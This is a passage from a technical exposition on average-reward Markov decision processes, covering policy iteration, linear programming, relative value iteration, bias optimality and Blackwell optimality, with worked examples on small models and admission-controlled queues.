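If both conditions hold, both terms of the identity are 0. Conversely, a gain-optimal policy has gain g, and any policy's gain satisfies g = Pg, so the steering term is 0 and the other term must be 0 too. The bracket in that other term is never positive when the actions preserve the optimal gain, and P* gives every recurrent state positive weight, so the bracket must be 0 in all recurrent states. The argument works for any solution h, so we can use any of them for the check.

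Both parts of the condition are needed. Quick attains the maximum in its recurrent states, B and C, because each has only one action. It is still not gain-optimal, because it does not preserve the optimal gain in A.

The total reward over T steps shows why the loss of 3 disappears. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) computes this total as Tg + h − Pᵀh, where g and h are the optimal gain and bias, minus all the shortfalls in the bias equation along the way. The paper considers communicating models, but the derivation works for any policy that preserves the optimal gain. From A, slow earns T + 2 − 0 − 3 = T − 1. The shortfall occurs once, so it lowers the average reward per step by 3/T, which tends to 0. If the process returned to A every ten steps, the same shortfall would lower the gain by 0.3.

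### Policy iteration

Howard's policy iteration for multichain models starts from any policy and repeats these steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy by solving g = Pg and g + h = r + Ph, with P*h = 0.
2. In each state, find the actions with the highest Σ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′). If the current action is not among them, switch to one that is. If any state has switched, return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, among the actions that attain this maximum, find those with the highest r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′). Again, switch only where the current action is not among them. If any state has switched, return to step 1. If none has, stop.

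The method requires no assumptions about the structure of the model, but the user must know all rewards and transition probabilities. It returns the optimal gain and a policy whose gain and bias satisfy both optimality equations. Such a policy is called Bellman-optimal, though it may not be bias-optimal.

The table shows a run on the four-state model, starting from quick. Ties between new actions go to whichever comes first in the order quick, slow, late, early.

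| Action in A | Gain of A, B, C, D | Bias of A, B, C, D | Comparison in A | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 10, 0, 0, 3 | Next-state gain: quick 0, others 1 | slow |
| slow | 1, 1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 0, 3 | Equal gains; bias scores: slow 0, late 3, early 3 | late |
| late | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 0, 3 | Equal gains; bias scores: slow 0, late 3, early 3 | late (stop) |

The gain is optimal after the first switch, and the second switch raises only the bias. If the method had broken ties in the opposite order, it would have gone straight from quick to early.

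We can see why the method must end by inserting the old policy's g and h into the identity, with P, H and r from the new policy. If step 2 has just changed some actions, then Pg > g in the changed states and Pg = g elsewhere. Since P*(Pg − g) = 0, the changed states are transient under the new policy, so its recurrent states keep their old actions and the term with P* is 0. The change in gain is therefore H(Pg − g), the sum over changed states of Pg − g times the expected number of visits. It is positive in the changed states and nonnegative elsewhere.

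After a switch in step 3, Pg = g and the change in gain is P*(r + Ph − g − h), which is never negative. If the gain doesn't change in any state, the switch has changed actions only in transient states, and the bias rises in each of those states and falls in none. Each round therefore improves the gain or, if the gain stays the same, the bias, so no policy can recur. Since there are finitely many policies, the algorithm stops.

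This proof requires keeping the current action on a tie. Late and early both score 3, whichever of them is the current policy, so a program that breaks the tie afresh in every round can alternate between them forever. The condition P*h = 0 also matters because it fixes the free constant of each recurrent class. If the program leaves these constants to the linear solver, they can differ from round to round, and scores that depend on them no longer improve consistently.

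A simpler version for unichain models uses one number for the gain and omits step 2. It fails at the first evaluation on the four-state model, since g would have to be 1 at B and 0 at C. It can also fail on communicating models. For example, the policy that stays in both states of the stay-or-move pair has two recurrent classes. *An improved algorithm for solving communicating average reward Markov decision processes* (1991) avoids the nested equations for communicating models by selecting only policies with one recurrent class, which works because a communicating model always has an optimal policy with one recurrent class.

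Howard's method terminates after finitely many rounds, but John Fearnley showed in 2010 that it can need exponentially many in models with random transitions. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) proves the same for deterministic models. Even with at most four actions per state and every state reachable from every other, the number of rounds before any state attains its optimal gain can grow exponentially with the number of states. In the paper's discounted construction, the successive policies follow the steps of a binary counter.

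The trouble comes from changing many states at once after a single evaluation. Zhong and Ye also analyse a variant that changes the action in only one state, choosing the state and action with the largest improvement, and then re-evaluates. On deterministic average-reward models with N states and M state-action pairs, it needs at most on the order of N³M² log²(2N) rounds, however large the rewards are. Howard's method is also fast on these models if the rewards are non-negative whole numbers no larger than a fixed power of N.

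### Linear programming

Linear programming replaces the maxima with inequalities. The program for a general model is to minimise the sum of g(s) over all states, subject to the following constraints for every state s and action a:

g(s) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′)

g(s) + h(s) ≥ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′)

Steps 2 and 3 of the proof above show that any g satisfying the constraints is at least as high as every policy's gain. The optimal gain, paired with h + Mg for large M, satisfies the constraints, so it is the minimum. The false solution in the model with X and Y also satisfies them, but it is not the minimum because g = 0 satisfies them too and is smaller.

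The h in the solution is no guide to good actions. In the four-state model, raising h(A) to 100 violates nothing and leaves the sum of gains unchanged, and then no action in A satisfies its constraint with equality. We therefore take the policy from the dual program, which has two non-negative variables for each state and action, x(s, a) and y(s, a). It maximises Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) subject to two conditions for every state s′:

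Σ x(s′, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

Σ x(s′, a) + Σ y(s′, a) = 1 + Σ p(s′ | s, a) y(s, a)

The sums on the left run over the actions in s′, and the sums on the right run over all states and actions. If one process starts in each state, x(s, a) is the long-run average number of processes that are in s and take a, and y accounts for the flow from the starting states to the recurrent ones. The simplex method finds a corner solution. In each state, we then choose an action with positive x if there is one and an action with positive y otherwise.

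In the four-state model, the optimal x is 3 in B, 1 in C and 0 in A and D. The total reward is 3, the sum of the four optimal gains. The y values in A sum to 1, and the solver can place this total on slow, late or early without changing the result. Placing it on quick would move one process from B to C and reduce the total reward to 2. Linear programming can therefore return slow, which is gain-optimal but not Bellman-optimal, whereas policy iteration never stops at slow.

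If the optimal gain is constant, we can use a smaller linear program that has a single number g and no gain constraints. In its dual, x gives the long-run share of steps spent on each state-action pair, and these shares sum to 1. In a unichain model, we can choose any action in the states where x is 0. In a weakly communicating model, we must choose actions there that lead to the states with positive x. If we apply the smaller program to the four-state model by mistake, it gives a gain of 1 for every state, including C. Its dual puts all the weight on B and doesn't determine the action in A, so the unichain rule would allow the action "quick" there.

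Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that linear programming computes average-optimal policies efficiently, while virtually all recent algorithms need strong assumptions about the chains.

### Relative value iteration

Linear programs and exact evaluations become expensive in large models, where value iteration needs only repeated passes over the transitions. Let T be the same operation as in discounted value iteration, but with γ = 1. The results grow without limit when we apply T repeatedly, because each pass adds about one step's gain. Douglas White proposed a remedy in 1963, which is to subtract the value of a fixed reference state after each pass:

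1. Start with h = 0 in all states and choose a reference state.
2. Compute Th.
3. Find the largest and the smallest entry of Th − h. If they differ by less than a chosen tolerance ε, stop and return the policy that attains the maxima in Th.
4. Otherwise, subtract the reference state's entry of Th from all entries of Th, use the result as the new h, and return to step 2.

The stopping rule guarantees that the returned policy's gain is within ε of the optimum from every state. That gain is P*(r + Ph − h) = P*(Th − h), an average of entries of Th − h, so it is at least the smallest entry. For any other policy, r + Ph − h is at most Th − h, so its gain is at most the largest entry. The algorithm stops only when these two entries differ by at most ε. It returns a nearly gain-optimal policy, an interval that contains the optimal gain, and approximate relative values.

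However, the iteration may never meet this stopping rule. A textbook result guarantees convergence for unichain models in which all gain-optimal policies are aperiodic. Periodicity can prevent convergence even when there are no actions to choose between. In the loop where X earns 1 and Y earns −1, with X as the reference, h alternates between (0, 0) and (0, −2). The entry for X in Th alternates between 1 and −1, and the span of Th − h is always 2. Taking the midpoint between the old h and the new one after each pass fixes this. In this example, the first pass then gives (0, −1), which is the exact solution.

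The method fails in another way when several recurrent classes have different gains. In the four-state model with B as the reference, the relative value of C falls by 1 with every pass. Th − h approaches the optimal gains (1, 1, 0, 1), whose span is 1, so the method never stops if the tolerance is below 1. The chosen action in A is quick at first and changes to late or early only after more than seven passes, when the accumulated income in B exceeds the 10 from quick.

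### How fast value iteration converges

*Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) gives bounds that hold after any number k of passes, whereas most earlier results concerned only the limit. Let d be the largest difference between the starting list and a solution h of the optimality equations. For plain value iteration, the total change divided by k is within 2d/k of the optimal gain, even in multichain models. Although this estimates the optimal gain, the policy that attains the maxima may still be bad.

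Two modifications give policies whose gain approaches the optimum in all weakly communicating models, whether periodic or not. With averaging, the shortfall in gain after k passes is at most 4d/√(πk), where π is the usual constant. With anchoring, which mixes in the starting list with a weight of 2/(k+2), the shortfall is at most 8d/(k+1). After 999 passes, these bounds are about 0.07d and 0.008d. Subtracting a constant from every entry does not change the chosen actions, so the bounds also hold for the relative versions.

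Lee and Ryu also show that anchoring is close to the best possible among methods that only combine the results of earlier passes. They construct a model with one action per state in which the error in the optimality equation after k passes of such a method is at least d/(k+1). The model needs at least k + 2 states, so the bound applies to large models early in the computation and does not rule out faster convergence later. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025) shows geometric convergence of value iteration, measured by the span. This cannot hold for plain value iteration on every periodic model, since it never converges on the loop above.

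In multichain models, the policy must also steer towards the best recurrent class. Lee and Ryu's bound for this case holds only after a number of passes proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest positive drop in expected optimal gain that a single action can cause. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a state whose optimal gain is lower by 1, the bound holds only after millions of passes.

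*Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, by Matthew Zurek and Yudong Chen, gives an algorithm that avoids this waiting time. It makes n plain passes, estimates each state's gain from the total change, and then makes n anchored passes with that estimate subtracted. For rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall in gain is at most about (13 + 10D/3)·d/n, where D is the largest expected number of steps on which any policy takes an action that lowers the optimal gain. D never exceeds 1/Δ and can be far smaller. In the four-state model it is 1, because the action quick can be taken only once.

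When n is at least 4d/Δ, the D term disappears and the bound matches the best known rate for weakly communicating models. The error in the optimality equation shrinks at that rate from the start, which refutes a conjecture by Lee and Ryu that general models are harder in this respect. It remains open whether the D term in the policy's shortfall is unavoidable when n is small.

Yu and Heidt give a method for learning from data that treats steering as a completely separate problem. They apply relative value iteration within each communicating part of the model, where the optimal gain is constant, and then solve a total-reward problem to decide which part to steer towards.

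## Choosing among gain-optimal policies by their bias

A gain-optimal policy can still lose reward early on, because a finite loss doesn't change the long-run average. Lewis and Puterman describe a warehouse manager whose ordering rule achieves the lowest possible average cost. The manager could follow any other rule for any finite time, then switch to this one, and have the same average cost. Bias optimality also takes these early differences into account. A policy is bias-optimal if it is gain-optimal and no other gain-optimal policy has a higher bias from any state.

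Bias optimality can also be described in terms of running total rewards. A policy is average-overtaking optimal if its lead in total expected reward over any other policy, averaged over the first N steps, has a limit inferior of at least zero as N grows. Lippman (1969) shows in *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming* that in finite models these policies are exactly the bias-optimal ones.

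### A two-state model with tied gains

Victor Boone and Adrienne Tuynman open *Towards Blackwell Optimality* with a model that has two states, s₁ and s₂, and no randomness in the moves. Staying earns 2 in either state. Moving from s₂ to s₁ earns 3, and moving from s₁ to s₂ earns 0. There are four policies:

| Policy | Action in s₁ | Action in s₂ | Gain | Bias of s₁ and s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| settle in s₁ | stay | move | 2 | 0, 1 |
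| settle in s₂ | move | stay | 2 | −2, 0 |
| stay in both | stay | stay | 2 | 0, 0 |
| keep moving | move | move | 1.5 | −0.75, 0.75 |

Of the three policies that tie on gain, "settle in s₁" has the highest bias from both states, so it is bias-optimal. It collects the reward of 3 once and never incurs the penalty for moving in the other direction. If staying in s₂ earned even slightly more than 2, the tie would break and "settle in s₂" would be the only gain-optimal policy. This sensitivity is a problem for a program that has to estimate the rewards.

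### Why the gain and bias equations are not enough

The optimal gain is 2 from both states, so every action satisfies the gain equation. In the bias equation, staying always gives exactly g + h(s), since it earns 2 and leads back to the same state. The equation therefore holds whenever moving is no better than staying:

- in s₁, 0 + h(s₂) ≤ 2 + h(s₁), so h(s₂) is at most h(s₁) + 2
- in s₂, 3 + h(s₁) ≤ 2 + h(s₂), so h(s₂) is at least h(s₁) + 1

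Any h in which the value of s₂ exceeds the value of s₁ by between 1 and 2 is a solution. In a unichain model, two solutions can differ only by a constant, but here the difference between the states can also vary. Schweitzer and Federgruen, in *The Functional Equations of Undiscounted Markov Renewal Programming*, show that the solutions always have a definite number of free constants, but that these constants are independent only locally. This model has two such constants. Starting from h = (0, 1.5), we can change either value without changing the other, but only by up to 0.5.

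The policy "settle in s₁" attains the maxima only for solutions in which the difference is 1, "settle in s₂" only for those in which it is 2, and "stay in both" for every solution.

This freedom can make Howard's policy iteration stop before it reaches a bias-optimal policy. Suppose it starts from the policy settle in s₂, whose bias is (−2, 0). In s₁, moving and staying both score 0, so the method keeps the current action. In s₂, staying scores 2 and moving scores 3 − 2 = 1. The method therefore stops at once, although settle in s₁ has a bias that is higher by 2 in s₁ and by 1 in s₂. Moving from s₂ scores too low because the value of −2 for s₁ assumes that the process will return to s₂ at a loss of 2.

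### Two meanings of "Bellman-optimal"

Settle in s₂ is Bellman-optimal in the sense used so far, because its own gain and bias satisfy both optimality equations. Boone and Tuynman define the term this way, by comparing each action with the policy's own bias. Gast and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a policy is Bellman-optimal if it attains the maxima for some solution h, even if h is not its own bias.

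The two notions differ in Boone and Tuynman's own example, although they say that the notions coincide. The policy that stays in both states attains the maxima for h = (0, 1), so it is Bellman-optimal under Gast and colleagues' definition. It fails the stricter test because its own bias is (0, 0), and with those values moving from s₂ scores 3 while staying scores 2.

The looser definition makes sense for problems that end. Gast and colleagues equate it with canonical optimality, which means being optimal for every finite horizon when ending in state s gives a final reward of h(s). Suppose the final reward is 0 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. A process that stays in s₂ for T steps then earns 2T + 1, and one that moves to s₁ first earns the same, 3 + 2(T − 1). Without the final reward, staying earns 1 less. A process that never ends has no final reward, so stay in both is worse from s₂ than settle in s₁.

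The definitions can disagree only about policies with several recurrent classes, so they agree in every unichain model. If a policy has one recurrent class and attains the maxima for some h, then h differs from the policy's own bias by a constant, and adding a constant to all values doesn't change how actions compare.

Every bias-optimal policy is Bellman-optimal in both senses. If some action that preserves the optimal gain scored higher with the optimal bias, switching to it would raise the gain or the bias, but both are already optimal. A policy can be Bellman-optimal in both senses without being bias-optimal, as settle in s₂ shows. Gain optimality is weaker still, since slow, in the four-state model, is gain-optimal but not Bellman-optimal in either sense.

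### The third equation

One more equation settles the bias. Let B(s) be the set of actions in G(s) that attain the maximum in the bias equation. The third optimality equation is

h(s) + w(s) = max over a in B(s) of Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′)

Cao and Zhang (2005), in *Bias Optimality for Multichain Markov Decision Processes*, call w the bias offset. If we move h(s) to the right-hand side, the equation becomes a bias equation for an average-reward problem with gain 0 and reward −h(s) in state s.

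The reward is −h because of how relative values and biases are related. If a policy uses only actions in B(s), then h is one of its relative value functions, and its bias is h − P*h. Since −P*h is the long-run average of −h, the policy with the highest average of −h has the highest bias among these policies. The third equation sets this highest average to 0 for every starting state, which fixes the constants that the bias equation leaves free.

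In the two-state model, only one h passes:

- If the difference h(s₂) − h(s₁) lies strictly between 1 and 2, B(s) contains only staying in each state. The third equation then reduces to h(s₁) = 0 and h(s₂) = 0, which contradicts the difference.
- If the difference is 2, staying is still the only action in B(s₂), so h(s₂) = 0 and h(s₁) = −2. The equation for s₁ becomes −2 + w(s₁) = max{w(s₁), w(s₂)}. It has no solution, since the right-hand side is at least w(s₁).
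- If the difference is 1, staying is the only action in B(s₁), so h(s₁) = 0 and h(s₂) = 1. The equation for s₂ becomes 1 + w(s₂) = max{w(s₂), w(s₁)}, which holds when w(s₂) = w(s₁) − 1.

The solution h = (0, 1) is the bias of settle in s₁.

### The bias difference formula

To see why the equation works in general, we need a way to compare the biases of two policies. Cao and Zhang derive one for policies with the same gain and build their whole theory on it. In the notation used here, take a gain-optimal policy with transition matrix P, rewards r and bias h′. For any lists h and w,

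h′ − h = H(r + Ph − g − h) + P*(Pw − h − w)

Since H(r − g) = h′ and H(I − P) = I − P*, the term with H equals h′ − h + P*h. The term with P* equals −P*h, so the two terms sum to h′ − h. The formula has the same structure as the identity for the gain in the previous section. The term with H adds up losses that occur before the process reaches a recurrent class, and the term with P* averages losses that recur.

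Now let g, h and w solve all three optimality equations.

1. A gain-optimal policy preserves the optimal gain, so its actions belong to G(s) and r + Ph − g − h is never positive. Multiplying this shortfall by P* gives P*r − g, which is 0, so the shortfall is 0 in every recurrent state.
2. The term with H is then the sum of the shortfalls that the process expects to meet in transient states, and it cannot be positive.
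3. In recurrent states, the policy's actions belong to B(s), so the third equation gives Pw ≤ h + w there. The term with P* cannot be positive either. Hence h′ ≤ h.
4. A policy that attains the maximum in all three equations makes both terms 0, so its bias is h.

Cao and Zhang also prove that a solution always exists. All solutions share the same g and h, but w can differ, and determining it would require a fourth equation.

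The formula also gives an exact test. With h as the optimal bias, a policy is bias-optimal if and only if it attains the maximum in the gain and bias equations in every state and the maximum in the third equation in its recurrent states. A bias-optimal policy may therefore miss the maximum in the third equation in transient states, just as a gain-optimal policy may miss it in the bias equation there. In the four-state model, late does this in A. The third equation gives w(D) = w(B) − 3, so the score in A is w(B) − 3 for late and w(B) for early. Because A is transient, this difference does not affect the bias, and both policies are bias-optimal.

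### Three decision problems in sequence

The three equations are linked, since the right h for the third one is not known in advance. Eric Denardo's *Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem* (1970) splits the task into a sequence of three simple Markov decision problems. Either linear programming or policy iteration can solve each of them. The difference formula shows how such a sequence can work:

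1. Solve the average-reward problem to obtain the optimal gain g and any solution h of the bias equation.
2. Allow only the actions in B(s) and solve an average-reward problem with the reward −h. Write c(s) for the highest average from state s.
3. In each state, either stop and receive c(s), or continue with any action in G(s) and pay that action's shortfall in the bias equation. The process has to stop at some point. Write u(s) for the highest total from state s.

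The optimal bias is h + u. A bias-optimal policy takes the actions from the stopping problem until stopping is optimal, then takes the actions that attain c.

The stopping problem matters when the initial h is bad. Suppose the solver returns h = (−2, 0) for the two-state model, which is the bias of the policy that settles in s₂. The reward −h is then 2 in s₁ and 0 in s₂. In s₁ both actions are in B(s₁), and staying gives an average of 2. In s₂ only staying is allowed, with an average of 0. Hence c = (2, 0). Ending the calculation here would give h + c = (0, 0), the bias of the policy that stays in both states. But in the stopping problem the process can also move from s₂ to s₁. This action has a shortfall of 2 − 1 = 1 and yields 2 on arrival, so it nets 1, which is better than stopping in s₂ for 0. This gives u = (2, 1) and the optimal bias h + u = (0, 1).

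In a unichain model, c is the same in every state. Accepting a shortfall to reach another state then gains nothing, so we can skip the stopping problem. In *A probabilistic analysis of bias optimality in unichain Markov decision processes*, Lewis and Puterman (2001) therefore reduce the choice among gain-optimal policies to minimising an average cost. They use this result to explain why bias implicitly discounts later rewards, even on recurrent states.

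A state with a high relative value has above-average rewards still ahead of it, so a reward of −h(s) per step penalizes a policy for spending time in states where it is still waiting for those rewards. In the earlier model where the decision-maker in X can stay or loop through Y, h = (0, −1) solves the bias equation. The average of −h is 0 for staying and 1/2 for looping, which matches the difference between their biases. A decision-maker who loops receives the 1 before having to give it back, and so holds it half of the time.

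### Policy iteration for the bias

Veinott's 1966 algorithm reaches a bias-optimal policy by policy iteration. Cao and Zhang think that this work never got the attention it deserved, and they present their own method partly as a simpler route to it. Their method starts from any gain-optimal policy and repeats these steps:

1. Evaluate the policy by solving g + h = r + Ph and h + w = Pw, with P*w = 0.
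2. In each state, score the actions in G(s) by r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′). Break ties by Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′). Switch to an action that scores higher than the current one, and keep the current action if there is none.
3. If any state has switched, return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

Starting from settle in s₂, where Howard's method got stuck, the run is as follows.

| Policy | h of s₁, s₂ | w of s₁, s₂ | Comparison | Switch |
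|---|---|---|---|---|
| settle in s₂ | −2, 0 | 2, 0 | In s₁ both actions score 0 on h; on w, staying scores 2 and moving 0 | s₁ to staying |
| stay in both | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | In s₂, moving scores 3 on h and staying 2 | s₂ to moving |
| settle in s₁ | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | In s₂ both score 3 on h; on w, moving scores 0 and staying −1 | none |

The run passes through the policy that stays in both states, whose bias does not satisfy the bias equation. Once the process stays in s₁ instead of taking a loss to leave, the value of s₁ rises from −2 to 0, and moving there for the reward of 3 becomes worthwhile.

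The difference formula shows that the bias never falls. In it, h and w come from the old policy, and P and r come from the new one. The term r + Ph − g − h is nonnegative in every state because each switch raised the score on h or left it equal. The gain was already optimal and cannot rise, so this term must be 0 in the new policy's recurrent states. Any switch in those states must therefore have tied on h and raised the score on w, which makes the term with P* nonnegative too. Cao and Zhang show that if the bias stays the same in every state, w rises in some state and falls in none. No policy can therefore repeat, so the method stops after finitely many rounds.

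Martin Puterman's textbook version of Veinott's approach has two phases. It first makes all the switches that raise the score on h and evaluates the new policy. It uses w only when no state can improve on h. Cao and Zhang call their method one-phase because it uses both scores in the same round. They give reasoning, but no timings, to support their claim that it is generally more efficient. In a model with two unconnected parts, one needing a switch on h and the other a switch on w, their method makes both switches in one round, while the two-phase method needs two. In the two-state model it saves no rounds, because the switch on h becomes attractive only after the switch on w.

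The two-phase method can miss a policy with higher bias if it discards too many actions between stages. In Cao and Zhang's outline, the bias stage begins with only those actions that attain the maximum in the bias equation for the last policy's h. If the gain stage ended at settle in s₂, this rule discards moving from s₂. The bias stage then ends at stay in both, with a bias of (0, 0), and never finds settle in s₁. At this point only the gain equation can safely exclude actions, as in the one-phase method. The stricter rule is safe when every policy makes all states recurrent, because all gain-optimal policies then have the same h.

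Both methods use policy iteration, which can need many rounds. O'Sullivan and Veinott (2017) later gave methods that run in polynomial time. They consider policies whose discounted value falls short of the maximum by an amount of order ρⁿ⁺¹ for small interest rates ρ. With n = 0 the shortfall vanishes as ρ goes to 0, so this case covers bias optimality. *Bias optimality for multichain continuous-time Markov decision processes* (2009) derives a version of the difference formula for continuous-time models and proves that the corresponding policy iteration finishes in finitely many rounds.

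### Two admission limits for one queue

Ties between gain-optimal policies also occur in practical models, and queues are the best-studied case. Haviv and Puterman (1998), in *Bias Optimality in Controlled Queueing Systems*, consider a gatekeeper who decides whether to admit arriving customers to a single-server queue with Poisson arrivals and exponential service times (an M/M/1 queue). In the model, as Lewis and Puterman (2000) describe it in *A note on bias optimality in controlled queueing systems*, the gatekeeper receives a reward R for each customer admitted and pays a holding cost that depends on the number of customers in the system.

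Haviv and Puterman show that every policy whose gain and bias satisfy the optimality equation has a control limit, meaning it admits customers as long as fewer than a fixed number are present. At most two control limits are gain-optimal, and if there are two, they are consecutive. The policy with the larger limit is then the only bias-optimal one, and therefore also Blackwell-optimal. Their proof uses the third optimality equation.

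A version with room for two customers shows how the tie arises. At each step, a customer arrives with probability 1/2. Otherwise the server finishes with a customer, or nothing changes if the system is empty. Admitting a customer earns 6, and each customer in the system costs 1 per step.

- With a limit of 1, the system is empty half the time and holds one customer half the time. It admits a customer in a quarter of all steps, which earns 1.5 per step, and the holding cost is 0.5. The gain is 1.
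- With a limit of 2, the system holds 0, 1 or 2 customers a third of the time each. It admits a customer in a third of all steps, which earns 2 per step, and the holding cost is 1. The gain is again 1.

The vector h = (0, −4, −10), for 0, 1 and 2 customers, solves the bias equation. The policies differ only when one customer is present, where admitting the next arrival gives 3 − 1 + 1/2 · (−10) = −3 and rejecting it gives −1 + 1/2 · (−4) = −3. We break this tie by comparing the long-run average of −h under each policy. The average is (0 + 4)/2 = 2 with a limit of 1 and (0 + 4 + 10)/3 = 14/3 with a limit of 2, so the larger limit has a bias 8/3 higher in every state.

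Which limit is bias-optimal depends on when the customers pay. Suppose they pay the 6 when their service ends. Every admitted customer is eventually served, so the gains don't change and the two limits still tie. But each customer in the system now still owes 6, so the relative value of a state rises by 6 per customer present. The solution of the bias equation is now h = (0, 2, 2). The average of −h is −1 with a limit of 1 and −4/3 with a limit of 2, so the smaller limit is now bias-optimal, by 1/3.

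Deferring the payment lowers a policy's bias by 6 times the average number of customers in its system. This average is 1 with the larger limit and 1/2 with the smaller one, so the larger limit loses 3 more than the smaller one, which exceeds its lead of 8/3. Lewis and Puterman prove that in the original queue, if customers pay on completion and two limits tie, the smaller one is always bias-optimal.

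With more varied customers, the tied policies can differ more. *Bias Optimality in a Queue with Admission Control* (1999), by Mark Lewis, Hayriye Ayhan and Robert Foley, studies a queue with limited space in which customers offer different rewards. The gatekeeper sees the offer and the remaining space before deciding. Several gain-optimal policies may exist that behave quite differently, so a solver that reports only one can miss a better one. In the later *Bias optimal admission control policies for a multiclass nonstationary queueing system*, the same researchers let the arrival rates, service rates and capacity change over time in a known way. They show that every bias-optimal policy still accepts a customer whenever the offer reaches a threshold.

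## From bias optimality to Blackwell optimality

Bias optimality can still leave a tie that matters, such as the one between late and early in the four-state model. Blackwell optimality settles such ties by requiring a policy to be discount-optimal for every γ close enough to 1. It isn't obvious that every model has such a policy, because the optimal policy can depend on γ and might keep changing as γ approaches 1.

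### Why a Blackwell-optimal policy exists

In a finite model, the optimal policy changes only finitely often as the discount factor approaches 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) outlines the traditional proof, which combines Cramer's rule with the fact that there are finitely many policies.

1. The discounted values of a policy solve the linear equations (I − γP)v = r. Cramer's rule writes the solution of linear equations as a ratio of determinants, so each v(s) is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, or a rational function. The denominator is det(I − γP), which is not 0 for any γ below 1.
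2. The difference between the values of two policies from the same state is also a rational function. Its numerator is either 0 for all γ or 0 at only finitely many points. Two value curves therefore coincide everywhere or meet finitely often.
3. There are finitely many states and policies, so there are finitely many meeting points in all. Let γ₀ be the last one below 1, or 0 if there is none. Between γ₀ and 1, no two curves change their order.
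4. Pick any γ between γ₀ and 1 and a policy that is discount-optimal for it. From every state, this policy's value is at least as high as that of any other policy. The order stays the same up to 1, so the policy is Blackwell-optimal.

Step 4 works for every discount-optimal policy at such a γ. The Blackwell threshold therefore exists and is at most γ₀.

The meeting points also divide the range from 0 to 1 into finitely many intervals, each with one policy that is discount-optimal throughout. Dewanto and Gallagher credit this result to Richard Smallwood (1966). The four-state model has two such intervals, which meet at 7/8. Two curves can meet more than once, so the same policy may be optimal on several separate intervals.

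Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, computed the intervals for a version of Howard's taxicab example without radio calls. In each of three towns, the driver can cruise or queue at a cab stand.

| Discount factor | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.14 | cruise | cruise | cruise |
| 0.14 to 0.52 | cruise | queue | cruise |
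| 0.52 to 0.79 | cruise | queue | queue |
| 0.79 to 1 | queue | queue | queue |

Cruising earns more on the next trip in every town, but queueing is much more likely to take the driver to town 2, where trips pay best. Queueing reduces earnings on the next trip by 1 in town 2, by 3 in town 3 and by 5.25 in town 1. As γ rises, the optimal policy switches to queueing in the towns in that order, and queueing everywhere is Blackwell-optimal.

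### Comparing policies term by term

The existence proof gives no simple description of the winning policy. Veinott's sequence of criteria does, and it connects Blackwell optimality to gain and bias. A policy π is n-discount-optimal, for n = −1, 0, 1 and so on, if for every state s and every other policy σ

lim (v_π(s) − v_σ(s)) / (1−γ)ⁿ ≥ 0, as γ → 1

Here v_π and v_σ are the discounted values of the two policies, and the limit may be infinite. For n = −1, we multiply the difference by 1−γ, so only the gains matter. As n increases, we divide by higher powers of 1−γ, which magnifies differences that vanish as γ goes to 1.

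The Laurent series from the section on evaluating a policy shows what the limit measures. Write it as

v = (1+ρ)(g/ρ + h + ρy₁ + ρ²y₂ + …)

with y₁ = −Hh, y₂ = −Hy₁ and so on, where H is the policy's deviation matrix. Compare π and σ from one state, and let k be the first order at which their coefficients differ, counting the gain as order −1 and the bias as order 0. Let d be the coefficient of π minus that of σ. For small ρ the difference in value is close to dρᵏ. Since 1−γ = ρ/(1+ρ), the ratio in the definition is close to dρᵏ⁻ⁿ.

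- If k < n, the ratio goes to plus or minus infinity, with the sign of d.
- If k = n, it goes to d.
- If k > n, it goes to 0.

The condition fails only if k is at most n and d is negative. A policy is therefore n-discount-optimal exactly when no other policy has a better list g, h, y₁, …, yₙ from any state, where two lists are compared by the first entry in which they differ.

A policy that no other beats on the list up to yₙ is also unbeaten on any shorter list, so each class lies inside the one before. For n = −1 the list contains only the gain, and for n = 0 it contains the gain and then the bias. A Blackwell-optimal policy is unbeaten at every order, because a negative first difference would give it a lower value for all γ near 1. This also shows that no class is empty. The lists alone don't make this clear, because different states could have favoured different policies. Conversely,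 a policy that is n-discount-optimal for every n is Blackwell-optimal.

The higher terms also have a direct interpretation. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* defines yₙ as the policy's bias when the reward in each state is replaced by −yₙ₋₁. Cao and Zhang, who number the terms one higher, extend their weighted sum for y₁ to every order. In yₙ, the reward minus the gain at step t is multiplied by the binomial coefficient "n+t choose n", with a minus sign if n is odd. For y₂ the weights are 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. If the chain is periodic, the sums again need a Cesàro limit.

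Starting from A, early's reward is 2 above its gain at step 0 and equal to it afterwards, so y₁ = −2. Late's reward is 1 below its gain at step 0 and 3 above it at step 1, so y₁ = 1 − 2 · 3 = −5.

| Action in A | g | h | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| slow | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| late | 1 | 2 | −5 | 8 |
| early | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

We eliminate quick on gain, slow on bias, and late on y₁. Late has a higher y₂ than early, but this doesn't matter because its y₁ is lower, just as quick's bias of 10 doesn't matter because its gain is lower.

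Actions can tie on gain, bias and y₁ and still differ in discounted value. Suppose one action leads to the rewards 0, 2, 0, 0, … and another to 1, 0, 1, 0, …, with only zeros afterwards. Both have a gain of 0, a bias of 2 and y₁ = −4, but y₂ is 6 for the first and 7 for the second. Their discounted values are 2γ and 1 + γ², so the second is better by (1−γ)² at every discount factor.

### How many terms are enough

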